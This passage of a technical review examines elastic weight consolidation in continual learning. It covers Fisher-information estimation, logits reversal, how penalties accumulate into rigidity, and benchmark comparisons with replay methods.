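| EWC-DR | 50.2 | 29.4 | 66.2 | 35.0 | 38.2 | 21.5 |

EWC-DR scored highest in every column, beating EWC by 10 to 55 points. All the methods did worse as the number of equal tasks increased. On CIFAR-100 split into twenty equal tasks, EWC-DR scored 18.0% and EWC scored 5.5%.

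A large first task favours strong penalties, because a network that remembered the first task's classes perfectly and learned nothing afterwards would score 50%. On the ImageNet subset, EWC-DR scored 16 points above this, so it must also have learned some of the later classes. With ten equal tasks, a network that remembered only the first would score at most 10%, so the gains there can't come only from freezing the network after the first task.

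According to Liu and Chang, Online EWC's importance values also vanish as the model becomes confident. Yet on CIFAR-100 with a large first task, Online EWC scored twice as high as EWC, so the vanishing values can't be the whole reason for EWC's score of 14.6%.

### Which Fisher the EWC baseline used

Liu and Chang say they analyse the Fisher information, but they compute importance from the correct training labels, which gives the empirical Fisher. Their pseudocode squares the gradient of a mini-batch's average loss, and they say that ordinary EWC lacks the reversal step. They built their experiments on PyCIL and trained with mini-batches of 128 images. Their EWC baseline therefore almost certainly used the empirical Fisher computed from squared mini-batch gradients, whose values tend to be the smallest of the five kinds van de Ven compared. Liu and Chang don't report a baseline with the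 exact Fisher.

This makes the 36-point gain on CIFAR-100 harder to explain, because reversal also largely avoids the shrinkage from averaging over mini-batches. At the end of training, the mean gradient of the ordinary loss is close to zero, but the network hasn't minimized the reversed loss, so the gradients of the reversed loss needn't cancel out when averaged. EWC-DR may therefore have benefited from better relative importance values, from much larger values overall, or from both.

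The penalty strength also matters. Liu and Chang varied $\lambda$ from 1,000 to 50,000 for EWC-DR on ten equal CIFAR-100 tasks and found the best results between 10,000 and 20,000. They don't report a similar search for EWC. Based on the importance values in the five-class example, EWC would need a $\lambda$ of about 1.9 million to protect the correct class's output weights as strongly as EWC-DR does at 10,000.

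PyCIL's EWC code also trains each new task with a softmax over the new classes only, so training on new images doesn't lower the scores of old classes. If Liu and Chang kept this feature, EWC-DR avoided one of the main problems for class-incremental networks with a shared softmax. The baseline had the same advantage but still scored only 10.6% on ten equal CIFAR-100 tasks, about what it would get by remembering only the last task.

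Their vision-language experiment gives another reason to suspect that the baseline's penalty was too weak. They trained ViLT, a pretrained network that processes images and text together, on four tasks in order. VQAv2 asks questions about images, NLVR2 asks whether a statement about a pair of photographs is true, SNLI-VE tests whether an image supports a statement, and VCR poses multiple-choice questions that need common sense. The accuracies, in percent, were:

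| Method and time of test | VQAv2 | NLVR2 | SNLI-VE | VCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, just after learning each task | 67.9 | 72.9 | 74.6 | 59.3 |
| EWC, after all four tasks | 18.7 | 52.1 | 41.8 | 59.3 |
| EWC-DR, just after learning each task | 67.7 | 72.8 | 74.6 | 59.4 |
| EWC-DR, after all four tasks | 33.6 | 66.5 | 50.9 | 59.4 |

Reversal raised average final accuracy from 43.0% to 52.6%. On NLVR2, where guessing scores 50%, EWC lost almost everything the network had learned, while EWC-DR kept most of it.

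Yet both methods learned each new task equally well. EWC's penalty evidently wasn't strong enough to interfere with new learning, so a larger $\lambda$ might have reduced forgetting without making new tasks much harder to learn. Liu and Chang kept the settings of an existing benchmark and didn't test a larger value.

### Would the exact Fisher have worked as well?

The exact Fisher also approaches zero as the network becomes more confident, but more slowly than the empirical Fisher. If the network's probability of error falls by a factor of ten, the exact value falls by a factor of about ten and the empirical value by a factor of about a hundred. The low exact value is correct for small changes to the weights, but it can badly underestimate the effect of large ones, as with the one-weight classifier in the discussion of stale curvature.

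Suppose a new task again pulls that classifier's weight down to 0. The table shows how large $\lambda$ must be for each penalty to match the true rise in the old loss.

| Old weight | Old confidence | $\lambda$ with true Fisher | $\lambda$ with empirical Fisher | $\lambda$ with logits reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.2% | 4.8 | 261 | 0.087 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 65 | 193,000 | 0.022 |

Suppose two tasks ended with these different levels of confidence. Both must use the same $\lambda$, but the values they require differ by a factor of about 14 with the true Fisher, 740 with the empirical Fisher and only 4 with logits reversal. For large changes, logits reversal can therefore be more useful than an exact Fisher value.

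Logits reversal can restrict small changes that are harmless. With $\lambda$ at 0.022, the reversed penalty for a move from 8 to 6 is about 20 times the true rise in the loss. Only an experiment on real networks can show whether the better protection outweighs this drawback. Comparing exact EWC with EWC-DR, each at its own best $\lambda$, would separate the effect of accurate estimation from the effect of changing the importance measure.

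### The repaired penalty against iCaRL

Liu and Chang's supplement compares EWC-DR on CIFAR-100 with iCaRL, a replay method that stored 20 images per old class. The metric is average incremental accuracy, which is the mean of the accuracies measured after each task, including the first, over all classes seen so far. The first task had 50 classes when 5 or 10 tasks followed, and 40 when 20 followed.

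| Method | 5 later tasks | 10 later tasks | 20 later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 32.8 | 27.0 | 19.6 |
| iCaRL, ordinary output layer | 51.1 | 48.7 | 44.4 |
| iCaRL, nearest class mean | 58.6 | 54.2 | 50.5 |
| EWC-DR | 63.8 | 60.9 | 53.5 |

EWC-DR beat the better version of iCaRL by three to seven points without storing any images. An importance penalty can therefore outperform a well-known replay method in the class-incremental condition, at least with a small buffer and a large first task.

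The measure gives higher scores than final accuracy would, because it includes results from before the network had much to forget. With five later tasks, EWC-DR averaged 63.8% but finished at 50.2%. Liu and Chang don't give iCaRL's final accuracy or its results with equal tasks, where EWC-DR did much worse. They also don't test DER++, the stronger replay method in several other comparisons, and they warn that directly comparing exemplar-free methods with those that store images can mislead.

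### How much of the gap estimation error explains

In van de Ven's task-incremental experiments, computing the Fisher values exactly raised EWC's score by at most 1.6 points over the empirical Fisher. Direct comparisons of replay and EWC ranged from a 5-point lead for EWC to a 5-point lead for replay, so better Fisher values might sometimes let EWC match replay where it trails slightly. Logits reversal gained ten points on the vision-language tasks, which suggests that a poorly computed or badly scaled penalty can lower scores by much more than 1.6 points, but Liu and Chang didn't include a replay method in those experiments.

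The best evidence for the other two conditions is indirect. Van de Ven knows of few EWC implementations that compute the Fisher exactly, but the 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues appears to have used one. EWC still trailed replay with stored images by 17 to 68 points in these two conditions. If its diagonal values were accurate, estimation error would explain almost none of that gap.

The mini-batch shortcut could still lower EWC's scores in studies that use it, especially if they take $\lambda$ from code that computes larger importance values. Nobody has yet measured that loss by directly comparing the five ways of computing the Fisher values when the model is not given task identity.

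The choice of importance measure seems to matter more. On ten equal CIFAR-100 tasks, logits reversal raised final accuracy by 19 points. Masana and colleagues found a 25-point gap between EWC and replay on the same split, but the two experiments used different networks and training, so we can't conclude that reversal would close three-quarters of that gap.

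## Long task sequences and growing rigidity

An importance penalty adds new importance values to the existing ones with every task, so it gets stiffer as the sequence goes on. A common explanation for EWC's poor results is that after enough tasks every weight matters to some old task, and the network can no longer learn. Schwarz and colleagues built Progress & Compress partly to avoid this. We can see when this concern is justified by considering a single weight.

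### How penalties add up

Suppose $K$ earlier tasks all have their lowest loss at the weight value $a$, a new task has its lowest loss at $m$, and every task's loss is a quadratic bowl with a curvature of 1. Training on the new task with the summed penalty minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - m)^2 + \tfrac{K}{2}(\theta - a)^2$$

and ends at $a + (m-a)/(K+1)$. The weight moves 50% of the way to the new optimum after one earlier task, 10% after nine and 2% after 49.

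Joint training on all the tasks minimizes the same expression as the penalty method and reaches the same solution. If nine tasks favour 0 and the tenth favours 10, the best compromise is 1. Growing stiffness is correct here because nine tasks should outweigh one.

On standard benchmarks, joint training finds weights that do well on all the tasks, so a penalty that stops the network from learning the tenth task must be misrepresenting the first nine. It can overestimate their importance, assign importance to the wrong weights, or count some of the data twice.

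Overestimation is the simplest of these errors. If the penalties are ten times too large, the weight moves only 1/91 of the way after nine tasks, or about 1%. EWC's values can also be too small. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) traces this to old examples that the network fits well, which barely count in the empirical Fisher. Adding up many such values gives too little protection, however long the sequence.

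Misplaced importance can make rigidity grow even when the network has unused capacity. In a model with 100 weights, for example, suppose each task constrains one direction, at right angles to all the others, with a curvature of 1. Each direction involves all 100 weights equally. After ten tasks, 90 directions are still free, and an eleventh task could use any of them without penalty under the full Fisher matrix. The diagonal approximation assigns every weight an importance of 0.01 per task, or 0.1 after ten tasks, so it restricts all directions equally. Protecting the ten old directions properly requires $\lambda$ to be 10. A new task then moves only 50% of the way along its own direction, even though moving further would not harm the old tasks. After 50 tasks with the same $\lambda$, a new task moves only 17% of the way.

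In this example, the old directions still have a curvature of 1 after 50 tasks, but the penalty on them has grown to 5. Lowering $\lambda$ to 2 would correct the penalty and let the new task move 50% of the way again. So a fixed $\lambda$ that suits a short sequence can be too strong for a long one.

### Huszár's objection and the reply

Kirkpatrick and colleagues wrote that a third task could use either two separate penalties or one combined penalty, because the sum of two quadratics is also a quadratic. Combining them changes only how the penalties are stored. In *Note on the quadratic penalties in elastic weight consolidation*, Huszár (2018) objected that Kirkpatrick and colleagues had derived the penalty for two tasks and then simply extended it to more.

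Let tasks A, B and C favour the values $a$, $b$ and $c$, again with a curvature of 1 each. Training on A ends at $a$, and training on B with a penalty centred there ends at $(a+b)/2$. EWC now has one penalty centred at $a$ and another at $(a+b)/2$, so training on C ends at

$$\theta = \frac{1}{3}\left(a + \frac{a+b}{2} + c\right) = \frac{a}{2} + \frac{b}{6} + \frac{c}{3}$$

Joint training would give each task a weight of 1/3. Task A gets too much weight because the solution for B is already a compromise with A, and the penalty at $a$ counts A's data again.

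The first task keeps half the total weight however many tasks follow. The newest of $K$ tasks gets $1/K$, the same share as under joint training, but that share drops to $1/(K(K+1))$ when the next task arrives. The tenth task's share, for example, falls from 10% to 0.9%, while joint training would lower it only to 9.1%. Double counting therefore makes this learner forget a new task soon after learning it. It doesn't make the learner less able to learn the task in the first place, since the total stiffness is the same with separate penalties as with a single one.

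In his longer 2017 note, Huszár concedes that experimenters may never see this bias, because tuning a separate $\lambda$ for each task can partly offset it. In the three-task example, exact balance during training on C requires a strength of zero for the penalty at $a$ and two for the other, which leaves a single penalty.

In *Reply to Huszár*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2018) accepted that his assumptions hold for linear regression, but said they don't hold for the more complex tasks in their own study and argued that the question should be settled by experiment. They have a point, because a network's loss isn't quadratic and the Fisher values for task A describe the loss near the weights that solved A. Moving the centre of the penalty away from those weights introduces its own error.

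Schwarz and colleagues ran one such experiment on five permuted MNIST tasks, using a very small network with two hidden layers of 30 units. When training on each task was short (500 or 1,000 steps), separate penalties gave higher accuracy on the older tasks. With 10,000 steps per task, separate penalties made the most recent tasks harder to retain, much as Huszár predicted, while the network forgot more of the older tasks under the single penalty. Neither version was better in every case. Schwarz and colleagues deliberately left the settings untuned to imitate difficult problems.

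The dispute has little bearing on the gap with replay. In van de Ven and Tolias's comparison, both versions scored 20.0% on class-incremental split MNIST and about 64% on domain-incremental split MNIST.

### What the decay factor does

In the three-task example, online EWC's single penalty has curvature 2 and is centred at $(a+b)/2$, so training on C ends at the equally weighted average, $(a+b+c)/3$. *Continual World* (2021), a benchmark of robotic tasks, uses the same summed penalty. Van de Ven used online EWC to compare ways of computing the Fisher information.

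The decay factor $\gamma$ limits the sum. If every task contributes an importance of 1, the running sum approaches $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. Schwarz and colleagues apply the decay once more when training on the next task, so the penalty approaches $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. A new task can then move the weight at least $1-\gamma$ of the way to its own optimum, or 10% for $\gamma = 0.9$.

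The drawback is that old tasks gradually lose influence. The table shows how much each of ten equal tasks counts towards the final weight in the quadratic example.

| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 9 | Task 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Separate penalties | 50% | 16.7% | 1.1% | 10% |
| Single penalty, no decay | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Single penalty, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 5.9% | 6.6% | 13.8% | 15.4% |

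Schwarz and colleagues justify this fading by arguing that a network of fixed size must eventually forget something to make room for new tasks. They also found that a lower $\gamma$ could raise the final score when the network visited each task several times, since it could relearn what it had forgotten.

Even with decay, one task can dominate the others. In reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards, a network produces larger Fisher values when it assigns very high probability to the actions it chooses. Schwarz and colleagues therefore rescale each task's Fisher values to a common size before adding them.

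### Measuring forgetting and rigidity separately

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, proposed a measure for each problem. Let $a_{k,j}$ be the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $k$. Forgetting of task $j$ is the best accuracy the network ever had on it minus its accuracy now:

$$f_j^k = \max_{l<k} a_{l,j} - a_{k,j}$$

The reported figure is the average over all earlier tasks. The other measure, intransigence, compares the newest task with $a^*_k$, the accuracy that joint training reaches on it:

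$$I_k = a^*_k - a_{k,k}$$

The experiments tested EWC on split MNIST with five tasks and on CIFAR-100 with ten. The replay runs stored 10 images per class for MNIST and 25 for CIFAR-100. The table shows results after the last task, with accuracy in percent and the other two measures in percentage points.

| Method | MNIST accuracy | MNIST forgetting | MNIST intransigence | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 forgetting | CIFAR-100 intransigence |
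|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *With task identity* | | | | | | |
| Fine-tuning | 90.3 | 12 | 0.1 | 44.4 | 36 | 2 |
| EWC | 99.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 72.8 | 0.1 | 7 |
| *Without task identity* | | | | | | |
| Fine-tuning | 38.0 | 62 | 29 | 10.2 | 36 | −6 |
| EWC | 55.8 | 8 | 77 | 23.1 | 3 | 17 |
| Replay | 73.7 | 30 | 3 | 12.9 | 64 | −30 |
| Replay with EWC | 79.7 | 14 | 22 | 33.6 | 27 | −5 |

Most of EWC's 77-point intransigence on class-incremental MNIST can't be rigidity. Adding ten stored images per class cut it to 22 points at the same penalty strength, and a few old images don't loosen a penalty. The same change cut SI's intransigence from 80 points to 5. Fine-tuning, which doesn't constrain the weights, still has an intransigence of 29 points.

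Chaudhry and colleagues blame confusion between old and new classes, which the network never sees together in training. Their measure of intransigence doesn't distinguish between mistaking a new image for an old class and being unable to learn the new class. With stored images, intransigence was 3 points for replay alone and 22 for replay with EWC. The difference of about 19 points is a better estimate of the rigidity that the penalty caused.

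EWC's accuracy of 55.8% is also far above the 20% it scored in other class-incremental tests on split MNIST, probably because the output layer was different. With a softmax over all the digits seen so far, fine-tuning classifies the last task almost perfectly but averages about 20% across all tasks. Here fine-tuning averaged 38% and did badly on the last task too, as one would expect if the softmax in training covered only the two digits of the current task. New examples would then never lower the scores of old classes. Khademi Nori and Kim's labels trick, which masks the old outputs, scored a similar 33%. If this reading is right, the penalty adds almost 18 points to fine-tuning's accuracy when new examples don't lower the old classes' scores.

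The experiment provides little evidence about accumulation, though. The variant of EWC that Chaudhry and colleagues used updates its Fisher values during training with a moving average that gives the latest batch a weight of 0.9. Taken literally, this means that everything before the last ten steps contributes about one part in ten billion of the total, so the importance of earlier tasks never builds up. Their own method, RWalk, adds a second importance score and averages that score's old and new values after each task, explicitly to stop the penalty from becoming more rigid. With stored images, RWalk had an intransigence of 14 points on MNIST and an accuracy of 82.5%.

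They also varied EWC's strength by a factor of 100,000, apparently with stored images. Forgetting on MNIST fell from 19 to 13 points, but intransigence rose from 10 to 24, and average accuracy barely changed (80.3% and 79.1%).

Chaudhry and colleagues found that adding EWC to replay raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 12.9% to 33.6%, whereas Masana and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on the same ten-task split. Chaudhry and colleagues' plain replay was much weaker, with 64 points of forgetting, so a penalty could improve it more. Their replay alone caught up once it stored about 20 images per class on MNIST and 200 on CIFAR-100.

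### The trade-off in linear regression

*Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (Li, Wu and Braverman, 2023) proves that the same trade-off occurs in a simple model that learns two linear regression tasks, predicting a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The inputs are fixed, the labels are noisy, and one set of true weights fits both tasks, which Li and colleagues liken to the domain-incremental condition. During the second task, training adds a penalty of $\mu$ times the squared distance from the old weights, with every weight counting equally.

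They split the total error above the achievable minimum exactly into forgetting and intransigence. Forgetting is how much the first task's error rises during training on the second. Intransigence is the excess error on each task just after the model learns it. Their theorem gives a formula for both.

A model with two weights shows how the formula works. Suppose each task has 100 examples and the label noise has a variance of 1. The first input has an average square of 1 in the first task but only 0.01 in the second. The second input is always zero in the first task and has an average square of 1 in the second, and its true weight is 1. The theorem then gives these expected errors:

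| Penalty strength $\mu$ | Forgetting | Intransigence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Joint training has a total error of 0.02. Without a penalty, the second task's data constrain the first weight so weakly that fitting their noise ruins it. With $\mu = 1$, the first weight is preserved, but on average the second weight moves only halfway from zero to its true value.

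A moderate penalty nearly solves this example. Li and colleagues prove that no value of $\mu$ works for some extremely dissimilar tasks, and conclude that such problems need a more advanced penalty. EWC is meant to provide one by giving each weight its own importance value. In the two-weight example, a penalty of 1 on the first weight and none on the second reduces the total error to 0.02, the same as joint training. The trade-off here comes from penalizing a weight that the old task never used, so assigning importance correctly would remove the trade-off. The proof doesn't show that every quadratic penalty must become rigid.

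### New-task performance as tasks accumulate

Schwarz and colleagues measured how well a network learned a new Atari game after training on one to five others. The table gives the network's score on the new game as a percentage of the score a network reached when trained only on that game. Each experiment used four random seeds.

| Earlier games | Fine-tuning | EWC | Online EWC |
|---|---|---|---|
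| 1 | 117 | 55 | 53 |
| 2 | 125 | 53 | 53 |
| 3 | 117 | 53 | 49 |
| 4 | 105 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 98 | 54 | 57 |

They conclude that accumulating Fisher penalties tends to over-constrain the network. The penalties clearly constrained it, but the scores don't fall as games accumulate. Almost all the damage was there after a single earlier game. In the one-weight example, the distance a new task can move the weight falls from 50% after one earlier task to 17% after five. Game scores needn't follow that distance, but a strong build-up of rigidity should have lowered them at least slightly as games accumulated.

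Task similarity also mattered. On a series of similar 3D mazes, online EWC learned a new maze better after training on seven others, though it benefited less than fine-tuning did.

For a longer sequence, Schwarz and colleagues used 50 handwritten alphabets from Omniglot. After one pass through all of them, EWC averaged 67.3% and online EWC 70.0%, compared with 26.2% for fine-tuning and 88.3% for a separate network per alphabet. EWC's separate penalties required storing about 11.1 million numbers, 25 times as many as online EWC, with no benefit. With the $\gamma$ of 0.95 that Schwarz and colleagues selected, online EWC reduces an alphabet's importance to about 8% of its original value after 49 more alphabets. Yet online EWC retained the first alphabet about as well as EWC did.

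These experiments had no replay baseline, but De Lange and colleagues included one in their Tiny ImageNet comparison, which used ten tasks and provided task identity. Adding each method's average forgetting to its final accuracy gives its approximate accuracy just after learning, which was roughly 50% for EWC, 49% for MAS, 48% for fine-tuning and 47% for plain replay. In this comparison, the penalties evidently didn't stop the network from learning new tasks. The tuning procedure helped by weakening any penalty that reduced accuracy on the new task too much.

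In Wang and colleagues' image-generation experiments, the diagonal penalty made new tasks harder to learn. By contrast, Ritter and colleagues' Kronecker-factored penalty kept a small network above 90% average accuracy over 50 permuted tasks. A long task sequence doesn't have to make a network rigid if the penalty restricts the right directions and has a suitable strength.

### Loss of plasticity without a penalty

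Networks can become worse at learning even when nothing protects their old weights. Dohare and colleagues (2024) found in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that networks trained in the ordinary way gradually lose the ability to learn new tasks over very long sequences. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting the weights of a few units that contribute little to the output. It restores the ability to learn but isn't designed to prevent forgetting.

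The Atari experiments show a similar decline on a small scale. Progress & Compress learns each new game in a separate network, which has no penalty and can use features from the main network. It then distills the result into the main network, which online EWC protects. When the separate network kept its weights from one game to the next, its relative score on a new game fell from 131% after one earlier game to 101% after five. When Schwarz and colleagues reset its weights before each game, the score stayed between 125% and 129%. Fine-tuning also declined, from a peak of 125% to 98%.

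This kind of decline occurs without a penalty, so loosening one can't cure it. It also affects methods other than importance penalties, and training with a large replay buffer can reduce plasticity too. To measure the rigidity that a penalty causes, an experimenter should therefore compare the penalized network with a fine-tuned one after the same number of tasks. On Atari, that difference shrank from 62 points after one earlier game to 44 after five.

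### Forgetting or rigidity in each test condition

When the network knows the task identity, the balance between forgetting and rigidity depends on the penalty strength. On CIFAR-100, Chaudhry and colleagues used a strong penalty and found almost no forgetting but 7 points of intransigence, 5 more than with fine-tuning. On Tiny ImageNet, the more lightly tuned EWC lost 7.5 points to forgetting and showed no sign of rigidity. Forgetting and intransigence are both small enough in this setting that penalties can match replay.

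In the domain-incremental condition, researchers haven't measured forgetting and failure to learn later tasks separately on split MNIST, the benchmark with the largest gap. EWC's 64% there could come from either problem or a mixture. A mixture is plausible because Van de Ven and Tolias chose the penalty strength with the best average, and the conflict between similar-looking digits would produce both problems. Some evidence of forgetting comes from outside classification. In *SLE-FNO*, Elhadidy, D'Souza and Arzani (2026) trained a network to predict the stress that flowing blood exerts on the wall of an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, using 160 simulations and then three new configurations with eight simulations each. Replay was among the best methods at retaining the earlier configurations, and EWC was not.

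Class-incremental scores can suggest either forgetting or rigidity. With a shared softmax, EWC gets the last task right and nearly every older image wrong, which looks like forgetting. In Chaudhry and colleagues' experiment, it seemed rigid, keeping most of its accuracy on old tasks but getting most of the last task wrong. The larger problem in both cases was choosing between classes from different tasks. The network in Khademi Nori and Kim's experiment could still tell the classes within each old task apart, and storing a few images removed most of the apparent rigidity in Chaudhry and colleagues' experiment. Real rigidity adds to the problem, by roughly 19 points on the last MNIST task with a strong penalty, but the failure appears within five tasks, before a long accumulation of penalties could have caused it.

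## Re-evaluations that change the test protocol

Most of the benchmarks that produced the scores above share three conventions. The experimenter chooses the penalty strength using data from every task, classes never return after their task ends, and the accuracy figure doesn't account for the memory and computation each method uses. Several groups have changed one of these conventions and rerun the comparison.

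### Choosing the penalty strength

Some early studies found that EWC did badly on split MNIST even with task identity. Van de Ven and Tolias got 98.6% in that condition, and they attribute the difference to their much wider search for $\lambda$. They chose values several orders of magnitude larger than other researchers usually try. Telling two digits apart is so easy that the gradients at the end of training are tiny, and so are the Fisher values computed from them. A penalty with an ordinary $\lambda$ would then have little effect and leave the network near fine-tuning's 87.2%, so a narrow search could lower EWC's accuracy by up to about 11 points.

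The same wide search did not improve EWC's accuracy in the class-incremental condition, where it stayed at 20%. Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, found a similar result with variational continual learning, whose loss contains a term that plays the role of EWC's penalty. They multiplied that term by 10, 100 and 1,000 on class-incremental split MNIST, and also tried strengthening it only at the start of each task. Neither change improved accuracy significantly. They concluded that the term pulls the weights in the wrong direction as well as with the wrong strength.

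A poor choice of $\lambda$ can do more damage on a long sequence. Hsu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios*, built 78 two-class tasks from five image collections and gave the network task identity. They compared the best and worst penalty strengths they tried with two ways of training without a penalty. Adam is the optimizer that most of these studies use. Adagrad is an older one that divides each weight's step by the square root of that weight's summed squared gradients, so weights that earlier training used heavily move less. The average accuracies after the last task, in percent, were:

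| Method | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, no penalty | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Adagrad, no penalty | 77.9 | 73.5 |
| SI, worst strength | 66.3 | 51.9 |
| SI, best strength | 80.5 | 78.0 |
| Online EWC, worst strength | 61.1 | 54.6 |
| Online EWC, best strength | 82.1 | 79.6 |

Random guessing would score 50%. In the convolutional network, a badly chosen penalty did worse than no penalty, and the best penalty beat Adagrad by only six points. Adagrad required no tuning of a penalty strength and no knowledge of task boundaries.

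Someone using EWC outside a benchmark couldn't tune its settings on the full task sequence, because the later tasks wouldn't exist yet. Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, propose tuning on one dataset and testing on another. They split 200 ImageNet classes into two sets of 100 and divided each set into ten tasks. On the first set, they tried 30 random combinations of settings for each method, with five class orders per combination. They then trained on the second set with the best settings unchanged. They ran more than 8,000 experiments across all their datasets.

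Newer methods generally beat older ones on the dataset used for tuning, much as their papers had reported, but the newest methods did worse than several that were years older on the other dataset. In further tests on smaller sets of classes, iCaRL usually did worse than plain replay. Cha and Cho conclude that the usual protocol overestimates how well many recent methods work.

Their main comparison without pretrained networks included no importance penalties, so it doesn't show how this kind of tuning would affect EWC's score. EWC's score would probably drop more than plain replay's, because online EWC's score on Hsu and colleagues' 78-task sequence depended heavily on the penalty strength $\lambda$, which plain replay doesn't have.

 

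Importance penalties can do well even under a more realistic hyperparameter search. De Lange and colleagues chose each method's strength without looking at future tasks, and EWC and MAS still beat plain replay at equal memory on Tiny ImageNet when task identity was given. Cha and Cho object that this procedure requires extra training and has its own settings to tune.

### Permuted MNIST and separate output layers

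Farquhar and Gal argue that two popular tests make importance penalties look better than they are. In one of them, permuted MNIST, images from a new task look like nothing the network has seen. Outside a benchmark, new situations usually resemble old ones, and a network tends to be confidently wrong about them. Confident mistakes produce large gradients, which can overwhelm the penalty early in training.

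They checked this by training a network on one task and then examining its predictions early in training on a second. The entropy of the predictions, which is zero when the network puts all probability on one class, averaged 0.003 when the tasks were digits 0 to 4 and digits 5 to 9 (the split version), and 0.453 when the second task was a permuted copy of the first. Over 100 runs, gradients from the new data were also much larger in the split version, both in absolute terms and relative to the penalty term's gradient.

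The network was fairly confident about permuted digits on average. Its mean entropy was 0.453, which is equivalent to putting about 92% on one of the ten answers and spreading the rest evenly. Complete uncertainty would give 2.3, using natural logarithms. The average can hide a mixture of sure and unsure predictions, but low confidence may be only part of the reason permuted MNIST is easy for penalty methods. Strengthening the penalty term didn't fix the poor results on split MNIST, so gradient size can't be the full explanation.

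Changing the benchmark reversed one of the rankings. On permuted MNIST, variational continual learning without stored digits did better than a version that relied on 200 stored digits per task and discarded what the penalty term had learned. On class-incremental split MNIST, EWC and variational continual learning without stored digits both got only the latest task right. Adding 40 stored digits per task to variational continual learning helped, but the improvement appeared to come entirely from those digits.

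Farquhar and Gal also criticize the use of a separate output layer for each task, which prevents confusion between digits from different tasks. To isolate this effect, they trained networks with one shared output layer, exactly as in the class-incremental condition, but during testing they blocked the outputs for every task except the one being tested. All the methods succeeded on MNIST, and the Fashion-MNIST results no longer distinguished penalty methods from replay.

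This is useful evidence about the cause of the gap, because training was identical and only the set of permitted answers changed. Competition in the shared output layer had evidently not destroyed the network's ability to tell a 0 from a 1. But the test is easy. Even fine-tuning gets 87% on split MNIST with separate output layers, so success doesn't prove that the penalties preserved much.

*Temporal-Difference Variational Continual Learning* (2024) raises the same complaint, noting that methods with separate output layers already exceed 99% on the classic MNIST benchmarks. It proposes harder versions with a single output layer and a limited replay memory. Task-incremental tests are still reasonable for systems that know which task they are performing. Farquhar and Gal accept that some applications justify these tests, but want papers to state the assumption prominently.

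### Simple baselines and unused output units

Hsu and colleagues asked whether the penalties beat much simpler methods. One of their baselines, an L2 penalty, charges for moving any weight from its old value and treats all weights as equally important. They also trained without a penalty using plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies the same step size to every weight. On split MNIST, the accuracies over ten runs, in percent, were:

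| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, no penalty | 93.5 | 55.2 | 19.7 |
| SGD, no penalty | 98.0 | 63.2 | 19.5 |
| L2 penalty | 98.2 | 66.0 | 22.5 |
| EWC | 97.7 | 58.9 | 19.8 |
| SI | 98.6 | 64.8 | 19.7 |
| MAS | 99.2 | 68.6 | 19.5 |
| Replay | 99.4 | 95.2 | 90.8 |

With task identity, changing the optimizer raised fine-tuning from 93.5% to 98.0%, slightly above EWC. EWC's near-tie with replay in this column is therefore weak evidence that EWC helps, since unprotected SGD nearly ties with replay too. In the domain-incremental column, the L2 penalty scored seven points higher than EWC, although several of these scores varied by a few points between runs. Without task identity, none of the simple methods came close to replay.

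A less noticed experiment in the same paper comes much closer to closing the class-incremental gap. Hsu and colleagues normally added output units as new classes arrived. They then repeated the experiments with units for every class active from the first task, so that the network learned from the beginning to keep the unused outputs low. Here are the class-incremental accuracies in percent:

| Method | Split MNIST, units added | Split MNIST, all units active | Permuted MNIST, units added | Permuted MNIST, all units active |
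|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, no penalty | 19.7 | 19.7 | 14.0 | 42.3 |
| L2 penalty | 22.5 | 20.5 | 13.9 | 43.2 |
| EWC | 19.8 | 19.8 | 26.3 | 92.0 |
| Online EWC | 19.8 | 19.7 | 42.6 | 86.6 |
| SI | 19.7 | 20.9 | 58.5 | 79.4 |
| MAS | 19.5 | 20.0 | 50.8 | 73.8 |
| Replay | 90.8 | 89.6 | 96.3 | 96.2 |

On permuted MNIST, EWC's accuracy rose by almost 66 points, to four points below replay, even though it had to choose among 100 classes without being given the task identity. An importance penalty can therefore work in the class-incremental condition. The importance values also mattered, because the L2 penalty reached only 43.2% with the same output units.

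The change probably helps because the loss on an old image now depends on the scores of future classes, which gives EWC something to protect. This dependence can't be enough on its own, since split MNIST didn't improve at all. Images from different tasks overlap much more in split MNIST, which may explain the difference, but Hsu and colleagues didn't test this.

Keeping all the units active requires an upper limit on the number of classes. This seems a mild requirement, because a designer could include spare units.

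### Streams in which old classes return

In a standard class-incremental benchmark, a class appears in one task and never again. *Is Class-Incremental Enough for Continual Learning?* (2021) argues that this rule exaggerates forgetting and therefore the advantage of replay. A robot that handles household objects, for example, will keep seeing the same cups. Cossu, Graffieti and colleagues call this repetition natural replay, and they cite earlier object recognition experiments in which even a little of it helped and more brought the network close to joint training. They propose a way to build data streams with repeated classes but don't test any methods on them.

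In *Class-Incremental Learning with Repetition*, Hemati, Cossu and colleagues (2023) used a generator that divides each class's images into portions and assigns a fixed number of portions to each stage of training, so the network still sees each image only once. With ten digits and five stages, two portions per stage produces split MNIST, while ten portions per stage puts every digit in every stage. Four portions per stage is an intermediate case, in which each digit's images are divided into two portions.

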